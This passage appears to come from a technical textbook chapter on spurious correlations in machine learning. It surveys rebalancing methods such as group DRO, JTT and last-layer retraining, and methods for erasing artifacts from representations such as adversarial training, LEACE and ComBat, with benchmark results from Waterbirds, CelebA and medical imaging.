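A large network can also classify 950 patients by their scanner and memorise irrelevant details of the other 50, as the linear model did in Puli and colleagues' simulation. Its training loss is then close to zero for every patient, so multiplying a patient's loss by 10 barely changes it, and the weights stop having an effect.

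Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, demonstrated this with Waterbirds, the landbird and waterbird benchmark mentioned earlier. They built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background:

| | Land background | Water background |
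|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Balancing these 4,795 images gives an effective sample size of about 650 by the formula above. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. This balance makes it easier to measure accuracy in the rare groups and to tune a method, but a real validation set would usually have the same skew as the training data.

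A network trained in the ordinary way classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its worst-group accuracy on the test set was 60.0%.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Balanced weights make the groups count equally, but some groups may be harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

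$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Training keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, starting with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ a step size, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Update the model on the example, with the size of the update proportional to $q_g$.

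With $\eta_q = 0.1$, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight from 0.25 to about 0.29. Groups with high losses therefore gain weight until the model improves on them. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution, but Sagawa and colleagues show that for neural networks there may be no such weights.

Group DRO has the same problem with memorisation, because a model that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where ordinary training scored the same. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the artifact. A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, and group DRO then reached 84.6% on Waterbirds. The same penalty lowered ordinary training to 21.3%,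 because a model that cannot fit every example fits the common groups at the expense of the rare ones.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss makes training concentrate on the small groups. In the scanner example, this adds $0.2C$ for the groups of 25 and about $0.05C$ for the groups of 475. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but reduced average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

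After a wider search over settings, simple reweighting scored 88.0% on the worst group and group DRO scored 91.4%. Ordinary training scored 63.7%, so most of the gain came from balancing. The gap between reweighting and group DRO was larger on MultiNLI, where the artifact was negation words. Reweighting scored 64.8% there, slightly below ordinary training's 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

Group DRO needs an artifact label for every training example, but approximate labels can be enough. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the correct gender labels. Replacing gender with whether the person wore lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes lowered this to 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training.

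### Just Train Twice

Labelling the artifact in every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's mistakes to find the rare groups instead. The method (JTT) first trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. It then trains a second model from the start, counting those examples $\lambda$ times:

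$$\min_\theta \; \lambda\sum_{i \in E}\ell(\theta; x_i,y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E}\ell(\theta; x_i,y_i).$$

If the first model in the scanner example relied only on the scanner, it would misclassify exactly the 50 patients in the small groups, and $\lambda = 19$ would balance the data perfectly. The first model has to stop training early because once it has memorised those patients, there are no mistakes left to collect.

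On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. Those figures imply a set of about 257 images, and roughly half were waterbirds on water, where the background is a helpful clue. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model gets these wrong because waterbirds are rare overall. Removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each image in the full set with a random one from the same group still gave 86.0%, so JTT seems to work by changing the balance of groups. Mislabelled examples are a risk, because the first model tends to get them wrong too and the second then counts them many times.

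JTT uses no artifact labels in training, but it needs them in validation to choose $\lambda$ and the stopping time. Choosing these settings by average accuracy instead reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 62.5%, below the 72.6% of ordinary training. JTT can work with few labels. It still scored 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many.

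### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keep the ordinary model and replace only its final layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, so that the network turns each input into a fixed representation $\phi(x)$.
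3. Take labelled validation data and keep an equal number of examples from each group.
4. Fit a new logistic regression on $\phi(x)$, with a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$ that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
5. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

In the earlier scanner example, the representation consisted of lung clouding $c$ and scanner $s$, and one classifier predicted $\text{sign}(2c+3s)$. Refitting this classifier on balanced data can remove the weight on $s$ without changing the representation.

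| Method | Artifact labels in training | Artifact labels in validation | Worst group on Waterbirds, ordinary training → method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (Sagawa and colleagues) | All examples | For tuning | 63.7% → 88.0% | 97.0% → 95.1% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | All examples | For tuning | 63.7% → 91.4% | 97.0% → 93.5% |
| JTT (Liu and colleagues) | None | For tuning | 72.6% → 86.7% | 97.3% → 93.3% |
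| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | None | For fitting and tuning | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |

These results date from 2019 to 2022 and are mainly of historical interest. The results for ordinary training vary by 11 points between the studies, so small differences between methods from different studies mean little.

#### What its success implies

A new last layer can only use information that the representation already contains. If it fixes the problem, the original network must have learned the core feature but weighted it badly. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by running trained networks on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on data with the usual 95% correlation scored 93.7% on the worse of the two classes, close to the 94.7% scored by a network trained on balanced data. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong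 background scored 94%, although its worst-group accuracy on normal test images was 38.4%.

Those networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have been able to recognise birds before training on Waterbirds. The team therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit above a second picture, similar to those on which Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored the complex feature. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the core feature when the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but it did much worse when the picture was a car or truck. When the digit matched only 99% of the time, a new last layer came close to the best possible accuracy in all three cases. Retraining the last layer therefore fails mainly when the correlation is perfect and the core feature is much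 harder to learn than the artifact.

Even when the core feature is present, a new last layer may use it less fully than a retrained network can. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. When an image had the shape of one class and the texture of another, a standard network chose the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

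Results on medical data are also less encouraging than those on Waterbirds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations.

#### Why balance matters more than retraining

Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on held-out data gave large improvements over ordinary training when that data had better group balance than the training data, and no improvement when the balance was the same. Earlier work had reported that retraining helps even when the balance is the same. Hill and colleagues first suspected that this was because the network maps its training examples, but not the held-out ones, into tight clusters. They found little sign of such clustering within the usual training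 time.

A later method, automatic feature reweighting, doesn't need a balanced set. It weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$, where $\hat p_i$ is the probability the original model gave the correct label, and also adjusts for class size. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p_i = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one with $\hat p_i = 0.9$. Since the original model does badly on the rare groups, these weights roughly balance the data.

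### Methods that need no artifact labels

Two methods from 2026 also change only the last layer but do not need anyone to label the artifact. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the fact that the usual penalty on squared weights favours features that vary a lot. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the representation along its $k$-th principal direction, and $v_k$ the weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance 1. The penalty is then proportional to

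$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the artifact has a variance of 100 and the core feature a variance of 1, the classifier can get the same effect on the score from the artifact with a squared weight a hundredth as large. Whitening the features before fitting the classifier removes this advantage by making the directions uncorrelated and giving each a variance of 1. When the model can separate the classes, whitening also favours the uniform margins that Puli and colleagues recommend.

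On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points, and it also improved deep feature reweighting and automatic feature reweighting. On MultiNLI, it made no significant difference to an ordinary linear probe, perhaps because negation words are not a high-variance feature. Holstege and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds whose validation set is also skewed, with only 13 waterbirds on land, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. Whitening also would not help in the 90%/95% example with unlimited data, where the model relies on the artifact because of its higher accuracy, not its larger scale.

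Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, use the model's errors to decide which directions to correct. Their method, MARLA, sets aside a fifth of the training data and weights each example in proportion to $e^{\gamma(1-\hat p_i)}$, so that examples the model gets wrong count more. It finds the $k$ directions along which the weighted representations vary most, collects them in a matrix $V_k$, and adds a correction to the model's original scores $f(x)$:

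$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top \phi(x).$$

Training changes only the small matrix $A$, which starts at zero. Limiting the correction to a few directions leaves less room to overfit.

Without artifact labels even for tuning, MARLA scored 90.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training and 71.2% for JTT. A version of MARLA that could change the whole last layer scored 82.0%. Another recent method, Diverse Prototypical Ensembles, scored 91.0%. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%. MARLA cannot restore a core feature missing from the representation, and it assumes that the model's low-confidence examples indicate which groups the model fails on.

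### Choosing a smaller training set

Decisions that have nothing to do with artifacts can also change the balance of groups. Developers often train on a subset of their data to save computation, and many selection methods favour examples that a first model finds difficult. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested such methods on ten datasets. These are the worst-group accuracies after training on 40% of the data, with difficulty measured by how far the first model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label:

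| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| As balanced across groups as possible | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Hardest examples | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| Easiest examples | 30.2% | 79.0% |

On Waterbirds, the easy examples are mostly birds on the expected background, so keeping only those strengthens the shortcut. The result reverses on CelebA, so an example's difficulty is not a reliable substitute for artifact labels.

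In very small subsets, the choice of examples mattered even when the groups were balanced. When Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest ones gave worse results on Waterbirds than choosing at random. Hard examples are more likely to be mislabelled or very unusual, and a small subset has few other examples to offset them.

### When rebalancing fails

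Rebalancing the training data, like resampling a test set, cannot help if a group is empty. Last-layer retraining partly avoids this problem, because the original training data can lack a group as long as someone can collect a few examples of it afterwards. The grey-background test suggests this could work for Waterbirds, but the car and truck images show that it is not guaranteed to work.

Balancing one artifact also leaves unlabelled ones in place, and can lead the model to rely on them more. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that in any population divided into groups, there is at least one group whose omission from group DRO can produce a model that does worse on that group than ordinary training would, unless ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups. Group DRO still helped in their experiments on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of certain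 identities correlate with toxicity. With labels for only one identity, it raised worst-group accuracy across all identities from 48.0% to between 62.9% and 66.7%.

Finally, removing an artifact that carries real information makes the model less accurate wherever that information remains valid. In the 90%/95% example, accuracy falls by five points on data like the training set. Rebalancing improves average accuracy in deployment only if the artifact agrees with the label less than 90% of the time there. Above that rate, it lowers average accuracy but improves results in the small groups.

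## Removing artifact information from a representation

Rebalancing leaves the artifact in the representation, so a classifier later trained on that representation with unbalanced data can learn the same shortcut. A more ambitious approach is to remove information about the artifact from the representation, so that no later classifier can use it. The usual goal is marginal invariance, $\phi(X) \perp Z$, which means that the representation $\phi(X)$ is independent of the artifact $Z$. This goal conflicts with accuracy when the disease is more common at one source than at another.

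### Training against an adversary

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, train a network against a classifier that tries to identify where each input came from. An encoder with weights $\theta_f$ produces the representation, one classifier ($\theta_y$) predicts the label from it, and the adversary ($\theta_d$) predicts the domain, such as the scanner. With $L_y$ and $L_d$ for the losses of the two classifiers, the goal is

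$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\; L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d).$$

Ordinary training would adjust the encoder to help both classifiers. To prevent this, a gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. With learning rate $\mu$, each step is then

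$$\theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}, \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right).$$

The adversary learns to recognise the scanner while the encoder learns to make that harder. According to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin et al., 2015), training converges to a saddle point, where neither the adversary nor the encoder can do better by changing alone.

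### Matching distributions directly

Other methods replace the adversary with a formula for how much the representations from two sources differ, and add it to the training loss. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the covariance matrices $C_A$ and $C_B$ of a $d$-dimensional representation, and many versions also compare the means:

$$L_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_A - C_B\rVert_F^2.$$

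The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole distributions. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that is large when two representations are similar, and asks whether examples from the same source are more alike than examples from different sources:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b),$$

where $a, a'$ come from source A and $b, b'$ from source B.

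Suppose one feature is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability on scanner A, and is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 on scanner B. The means and variances match, so the CORAL loss is zero, but anyone can identify scanner A by checking for a value of exactly 1 or $-1$. With the kernel $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, $\text{MMD}^2$ is about 0.04, so training to minimize it would still push the two distributions together.

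Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that a representation passes all these tests if it maps every input to the same vector. Only the label loss prevents the model from learning such a representation.

### Linear erasure

Erasure methods edit the representation of a finished network. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe and criticise, repeats two steps:

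1. Train a linear probe with weights $w$ to predict the artifact.
2. Remove the direction that the probe used: $\phi \leftarrow \phi - \dfrac{w w^\top}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,\phi$.

It stops when a new probe does no better than chance.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) avoid the repeated probes in *LEACE* by proving exactly when a linear probe fails. Under any convex loss, such as the logistic loss, no linear probe beats a constant guess if and only if every artifact class has the same mean representation. Equal means are enough because a linear probe's average score for a class equals its score at the class mean, and the average of a convex loss is never lower than the loss at the average score. If all the class means are equal, the probe therefore does no better than a constant guess that gives every input the score at that shared mean.

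LEACE equalises the means while changing the representation as little as possible in mean squared distance. For an artifact with two values, let $v = \text{Cov}(\phi, Z)$, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the representation. The formula then reduces to

$$r(\phi) = \phi - v\,\frac{v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu)}{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

In the 90%/95% example, let the representation be $(c, s)$, with the core feature $c$ and the scanner $s$ each $+1$ or $-1$. Their correlation is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, and LEACE returns

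$$r(c,s) = (c - 0.72\,s,\; 0).$$

LEACE removes the scanner's own coordinate and also subtracts part of that coordinate from the core feature $c$. Without that subtraction, a linear probe could still partly predict the scanner from $c$.

### Batch correction

Biologists have long had to combine measurements from different laboratories. ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published for gene-expression data in 2007, assumes that each centre shifts and stretches every feature. For example $i$ from centre $j$, it models feature $g$ as

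$$x_{ig} = \alpha_g + \beta_g y_i + \gamma_{jg} + \delta_{jg}\,\varepsilon_{ig},$$

where $\alpha_g$ is the overall average, $\beta_g y_i$ the effect of known biology such as the diagnosis, $\gamma_{jg}$ the centre's shift, $\delta_{jg}$ its scale and $\varepsilon_{ig}$ random variation. The correction removes the shift and the scale:

$$x^*_{ig} = \frac{x_{ig} - \hat\alpha_g - \hat\beta_g y_i - \hat\gamma_{jg}}{\hat\delta_{jg}} + \hat\alpha_g + \hat\beta_g y_i.$$

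ComBat also pulls each centre's estimates towards their average across features, which makes them more stable when a centre has few samples.

The diagnosis term protects the disease signal, but a new patient's diagnosis is unknown. Without this term, ComBat can remove a difference caused by disease rates as if it came from equipment. Suppose a disease raises one feature by 1 unit and affects 30% of patients at hospital A and 5% at hospital B. The feature's average would differ by 0.25 between the hospitals even if their equipment were identical, and ComBat would remove that difference.

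### An adversarial layer for finished models

Stojnić and colleagues applied the adversarial idea to image models that other people had already trained. They added a linear layer $f$ after the model and trained it against a linear classifier $h$ that predicts an image's JPEG settings. The artifact labels were free, because the team recompressed ImageNet photographs itself. The layer starts as the identity, so at first it changes nothing. Training then alternates between two steps:

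1. Freeze $f$ and train $h$ for 10 epochs to predict the JPEG settings from $f(x)$, where $x$ is the original model's representation of an image.
2. Freeze $h$ and train $f$ for 10 epochs on a loss with three terms.

The team repeated this cycle 10 times. Let $m_i$ be the JPEG setting of image $i$, $M$ the number of settings and $u_i = f(x_i)$ the new representation. The similarity of two vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, is $\text{sim}(a,b) = 1/(1+e^{-10\,a\cdot b})$. The loss is then

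$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} = {} & -\frac{40}{N}\sum_i \log \text{sim}(u_i, x_i) \\
& -\frac{20}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i\neq j\\ m_i = m_j}} \log\big(1-\text{sim}(u_i, u_j)\big) \\
& +\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \text{KL}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\,\Big\|\,h(u_i)\right).
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line keeps each new representation close to the original. The middle line pushes apart images that share a JPEG setting, so that they stop forming clusters. The bottom line rewards the layer when $h$ assigns equal probability to every setting. This is safer than making $h$ as wrong as possible, because if a classifier with two options is always wrong, reversing its answers reveals the artifact.

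These results are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. "Interference" is the difference in object-recognition accuracy, in percentage points, between a test where the trace indicates the right class and one where it indicates the wrong class.

| Measure | Original | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting JPEG compression (6 options) | 37.3% | 31.2% |
| Predicting resizing (3 options) | 63.4% | 56.1% |
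| Predicting camera make (9 options) | 23.8% | 19.4% |
| Predicting aperture (17 options) | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| Interference from JPEG compression | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Interference from resizing | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Interference from camera type | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Object recognition | 78.2% | 77.2% |

Although the layer was trained only on JPEG settings, it also reduced the traces of resizing and camera make, but it did not make any of the traces unreadable. A new probe still identified the compression level 31.2% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Interference from compression fell by 70%, so the layer mostly stopped the trace from affecting which images look similar. Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion during the network's original training lowered JPEG prediction accuracy further, to 24.7%.

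The team also tested the layer with larger pretrained models on corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches (ImageNet-Sketch). It often improved accuracy, sometimes considerably. The gains were largest for the models most sensitive to these traces, such as caption-trained ones, while less sensitive models such as DINOv2 sometimes lost accuracy.

### What marginal invariance costs

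Suppose 30% of patients at hospital A and 5% at hospital B have a disease, and a model's predictions have the same distribution at both. Let $p$ be the share of patients that it flags. At A, it flags a share $p$ when 30% are sick, so it misclassifies at least $|0.30 - p|$ of them. The same reasoning at B gives at least $|p - 0.05|$. The two error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ therefore satisfy

$$e_A + e_B \;\ge\; |0.30 - p| + |p - 0.05| \;\ge\; 0.25.$$

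Flagging 5% of patients puts all 25 points of error at A, flagging 30% puts them all at B, and flagging 17.5% splits them evenly. For comparison, a useless model that calls everyone healthy has error rates of 30% at A and 5% at B, a total of 35 points.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general version: the error rates in the two groups sum to at least the difference in their base rates. This holds for any model whose predictions have the same distribution in both groups, regardless of its representation or the size of its training set. Approximate invariance only lowers the bound. If the model's rate of flagging patients is 10 percentage points higher at A than at B, the two error rates must still sum to at least 15 points.

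Zhao and colleagues proved a related bound for domain adaptation, where a model has labels from a source domain but not from the target domain on which it has to work. They measure differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\text{JS}}$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

$$e_S + e_T \ge \frac{1}{2}\Big(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{\text{JS}}(\phi_S, \phi_T)\Big)^2.$$

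The bound holds when the labels differ at least as much as the representations. With perfectly matched representations and rates of 30% and 5%, it guarantees only about 4 points of error, much less than the 25-point bound. But it also applies when the representations themselves are only partly matched.

Matching the distributions can fail even when disease rates are equal. In a counterexample from the same paper, source inputs lie between $-1$ and 0 and are positive above $-0.5$, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. A rule that calls everything between $-0.5$ and 1.5 positive is perfect on both. Shifting both sets onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes their distributions match exactly, but the upper half is then positive in the source and negative in the target, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 100%. Labels from both hospitals would reveal this mistake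 during training, but in domain adaptation the target has none.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with gradient reversal on three collections of digit images whose digit frequencies differed. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

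### Matching within each label

A perfect model can satisfy conditional invariance, $\phi(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, while flagging 30% at A and 5% at B, so the bound does not apply. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends criteria of this kind for the same reason.

To enforce it, developers can train a separate adversary for each label, or compute the CORAL or MMD loss within each label. Both methods require the diagnosis and hospital for each training example, and enough patients with each combination of the two. A batch of 64 scans split evenly between the hospitals contains on average only 1.6 sick patients from B, too few to estimate a distribution. Larger batches or oversampling help, unless a group is missing from the data altogether. Developers can also reweight the patients so that both hospitals have the same disease rate. Marginal matching then no longer penalises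 a perfect model.

No representation with a linear disease signal can satisfy the marginal and conditional versions of linear erasure together when the label and artifact are correlated. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove this, and the hospital example makes the reason easy to see. Suppose sick patients have mean representation $m_1$ and healthy patients $m_0$, the same at both hospitals. The hospital means then differ by

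$$(0.30\,m_1 + 0.70\,m_0) - (0.05\,m_1 + 0.95\,m_0) = 0.25\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

This is zero only if sick and healthy patients have the same mean, in which case no linear probe can detect the disease.

LEACE equalises only the overall means, so some information about the artifact remains within each label. In the $(c,s)$ example, its output averages 0.08 for sick patients on one scanner and 1.52 for sick patients on the other. He and colleagues therefore propose TC-LEACE, which removes the differences in means within each label. In the example, $c$ and $s$ are unrelated once the label is fixed, so TC-LEACE keeps $c$ intact.

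### When a weak adversary reports success

An adversary may perform at chance only because it is too simple. After LEACE, the number $c - 0.72s$ is 0.28 or $-1.72$ on one scanner and $-0.28$ or 1.72 on the other. Logistic regression can't use this number to identify the scanner, because its mean is zero on both, but a small decision tree can identify the scanner every time. Even a single threshold at zero is right 86% of the time, which is consistent with LEACE's guarantee because the guarantee covers convex losses and not accuracy.

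The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues note that a logistic probe trained to its optimum on those data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this result can't be used to judge whether the erasure works on new patients.

When an artifact is correlated with the label, it is unclear how accurately a probe should detect the artifact after it has been removed. Kumar and colleagues found that after adversarial training on MultiNLI, the adversary's accuracy at detecting negation words settled at about the rate at which negation agreed with the label. A representation without the artifact would give this accuracy if its core features still predicted the label. But a representation that retains the artifact can give the same accuracy, and Kumar and colleagues prove that training can lead to this one instead because it separates the labels by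 a wider margin.

Newer methods try to remove nonlinear information as well. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its edited representations with several kinds of probe. On a set of biographies, three additional kinds identified gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession stayed between 73% and 75%. On one of two other tasks, some probes remained about 7 points above the baseline. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that its method hides a concept better when it keeps fewer dimensions, but this also leaves less room for other information.

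### When removal takes the core feature

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe for the artifact can rely on core features even when the artifact's features identify it perfectly. If the core features also predict the artifact on the examples closest to the probe's boundary, using them widens the margin. INLP then deletes a mixture of core and artifact features.

Suppose a clean classifier diagnoses patients by the sign of $c$ alone, where $c$ can now take any value, and INLP's probe has weights 0.6 on $c$ and 0.8 on $s$. The projection replaces $c$ with

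$$c' = 0.64\,c - 0.48\,s.$$

Before the projection, a patient with $c = 0.5$ was positive on either scanner. After it, the score is $-0.16$ if $s = +1$ and $0.80$ if $s = -1$, so the diagnosis depends on the scanner. A second projection would erase this two-dimensional representation entirely.

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that could not rely on the artifact because it never varied in their training data. An ideal method would have left these classifiers unchanged. On MultiNLI, every classifier fell to chance accuracy unless negation and the label were uncorrelated in the data given to INLP. On two sets of tweets, where the artifact was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%.

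Stopping INLP when accuracy first fell did not solve the problem. In an artificial task where sentence length was the artifact and agreed with the label 80% of the time, changing the length after this early stop moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than it did before INLP was applied.

They also measured reliance with a spuriousness score, which compares a model $f$ with a clean one on the examples where the artifact disagrees with the label:

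$$\psi(f) = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of } f}{\text{accuracy of the clean model}}\right|.$$

The score is the fraction by which a model's accuracy falls below that of a clean model on the same examples, so a model with 60% accuracy where a clean one has 90% scores 0.33. Adversarial training reduced the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and made no significant difference on the tweets. When Kumar and colleagues started from a clean MultiNLI classifier, adversarial training made it rely on negation.

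Their proofs assume a frozen encoder, and LEACE does not use INLP's repeated probes. But LEACE also removes whatever part of the core feature correlates with the artifact. In the $(c,s)$ example, ranking patients by its output gives an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for $c$ alone. Fitting LEACE on data balanced across the four groups avoids this loss, because $c$ and $s$ are then uncorrelated and LEACE returns $(c, 0)$. Similarly, Stojnić and colleagues chose the JPEG settings themselves, so the settings did not have to correlate with what the photographs showed.

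### Recent evidence and who still recommends removal

He and colleagues tested LEACE on four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA. In all four models, information about the erased attribute remained among images with the same label. The gap between a check that ignored the label and one that accounted for it grew as the two attributes became more strongly associated.

The next experiment used chest X-rays to study pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. The diagnosis alone can therefore be a good predictor of whether a patient has a tube. If 80% of patients with tubes and 20% of those without have pneumothorax, ranking by diagnosis gives an AUROC of $0.5 + (0.8-0.2)/2 = 0.80$. In the real data, tubes were still detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a model trained to detect them across all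 patients did worse than ranking by diagnosis. The model's low overall score therefore did not show that the erasure had worked. TC-LEACE leaked a similar amount of information about tubes, but it recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE.

Batch correction has had mixed results in pathology. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained slide classifiers at increasing levels of association between centre and diagnosis (Cramér's V from 0 to 1), tested them on slides without that association, and averaged balanced accuracy across the levels. The batch-correction method ComBat lowered this average in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and way of combining patches, and raised it in 14, with a mean change of $-0.63$ points. Nine of the gains were on one dataset, CAMELYON16. On a breast cancer dataset, ComBat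 made 11 of 12 combinations worse, and the largest losses (4.0 to 8.5 points) were for CONCH and KEEP, the two models that were most robust on that dataset before correction. When V is 1, centre and diagnosis are perfectly associated, so no correction based on those data alone can separate them.

Other results are more favourable:

- Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, an earlier version of the PathoROB study, report that choosing more robust models and correcting their representations considerably reduced diagnostic errors, without eliminating them.
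- Nguyen and Ho (2026), in *fmMAP*, report that their correction made the hospital harder to predict for eight pathology models on average and tissue types easier to classify.
- *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* changes the model itself. It raised the robustness index by 0.048 to 0.366, and models tended to converge at around 0.9.

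Robustness may also not require removing all artifact information. Grisi and colleagues could identify the medical centre from the representations of all 20 pathology models they examined, with balanced accuracy of 91% to 100%. The figure was 96% for Virchow2, one of the two most robust models. The models differed mainly in whether tissue type or centre had more influence on which images were close together in the representation.

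The main argument for removal is that most users cannot retrain a foundation model but can correct its output. Kömen and colleagues include such corrections in their framework for that setting, and Stojnić and colleagues propose their layer for models already in wide use. Another argument, from He and colleagues, is that a hospital sharing representations instead of scans may want to hide sensitive details from recipients and cannot control what classifiers they train. Carretero and colleagues consider generic batch correction insufficient but still want better add-on methods. Kumar and colleagues advise caution with probe-based removal in sensitive applications, and suggest either training on pairs of examples that differ only in the artifact or constraining the model's predictions directly.

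## Training for stability across several sources of data

Differences between hospitals can show which features are safer to use, although removing hospital information from a representation treats those differences as a problem. If a metal token is associated with pneumonia at one hospital but not at another, while clouding of the lung is associated with it at both, clouding is the safer feature. In domain generalisation, a model learns from labelled data from several environments and then has to work in a new one from which it has seen no data.

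The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They imagine a collection of cow photographs in which 80% of the cows from one country and 90% of those from another stand on grass. Pooling and shuffling the photographs, as developers usually do, throws away the fact that the two rates differ. IRM uses it by looking for a representation $\phi$ whose relation to the label is the same in every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$:

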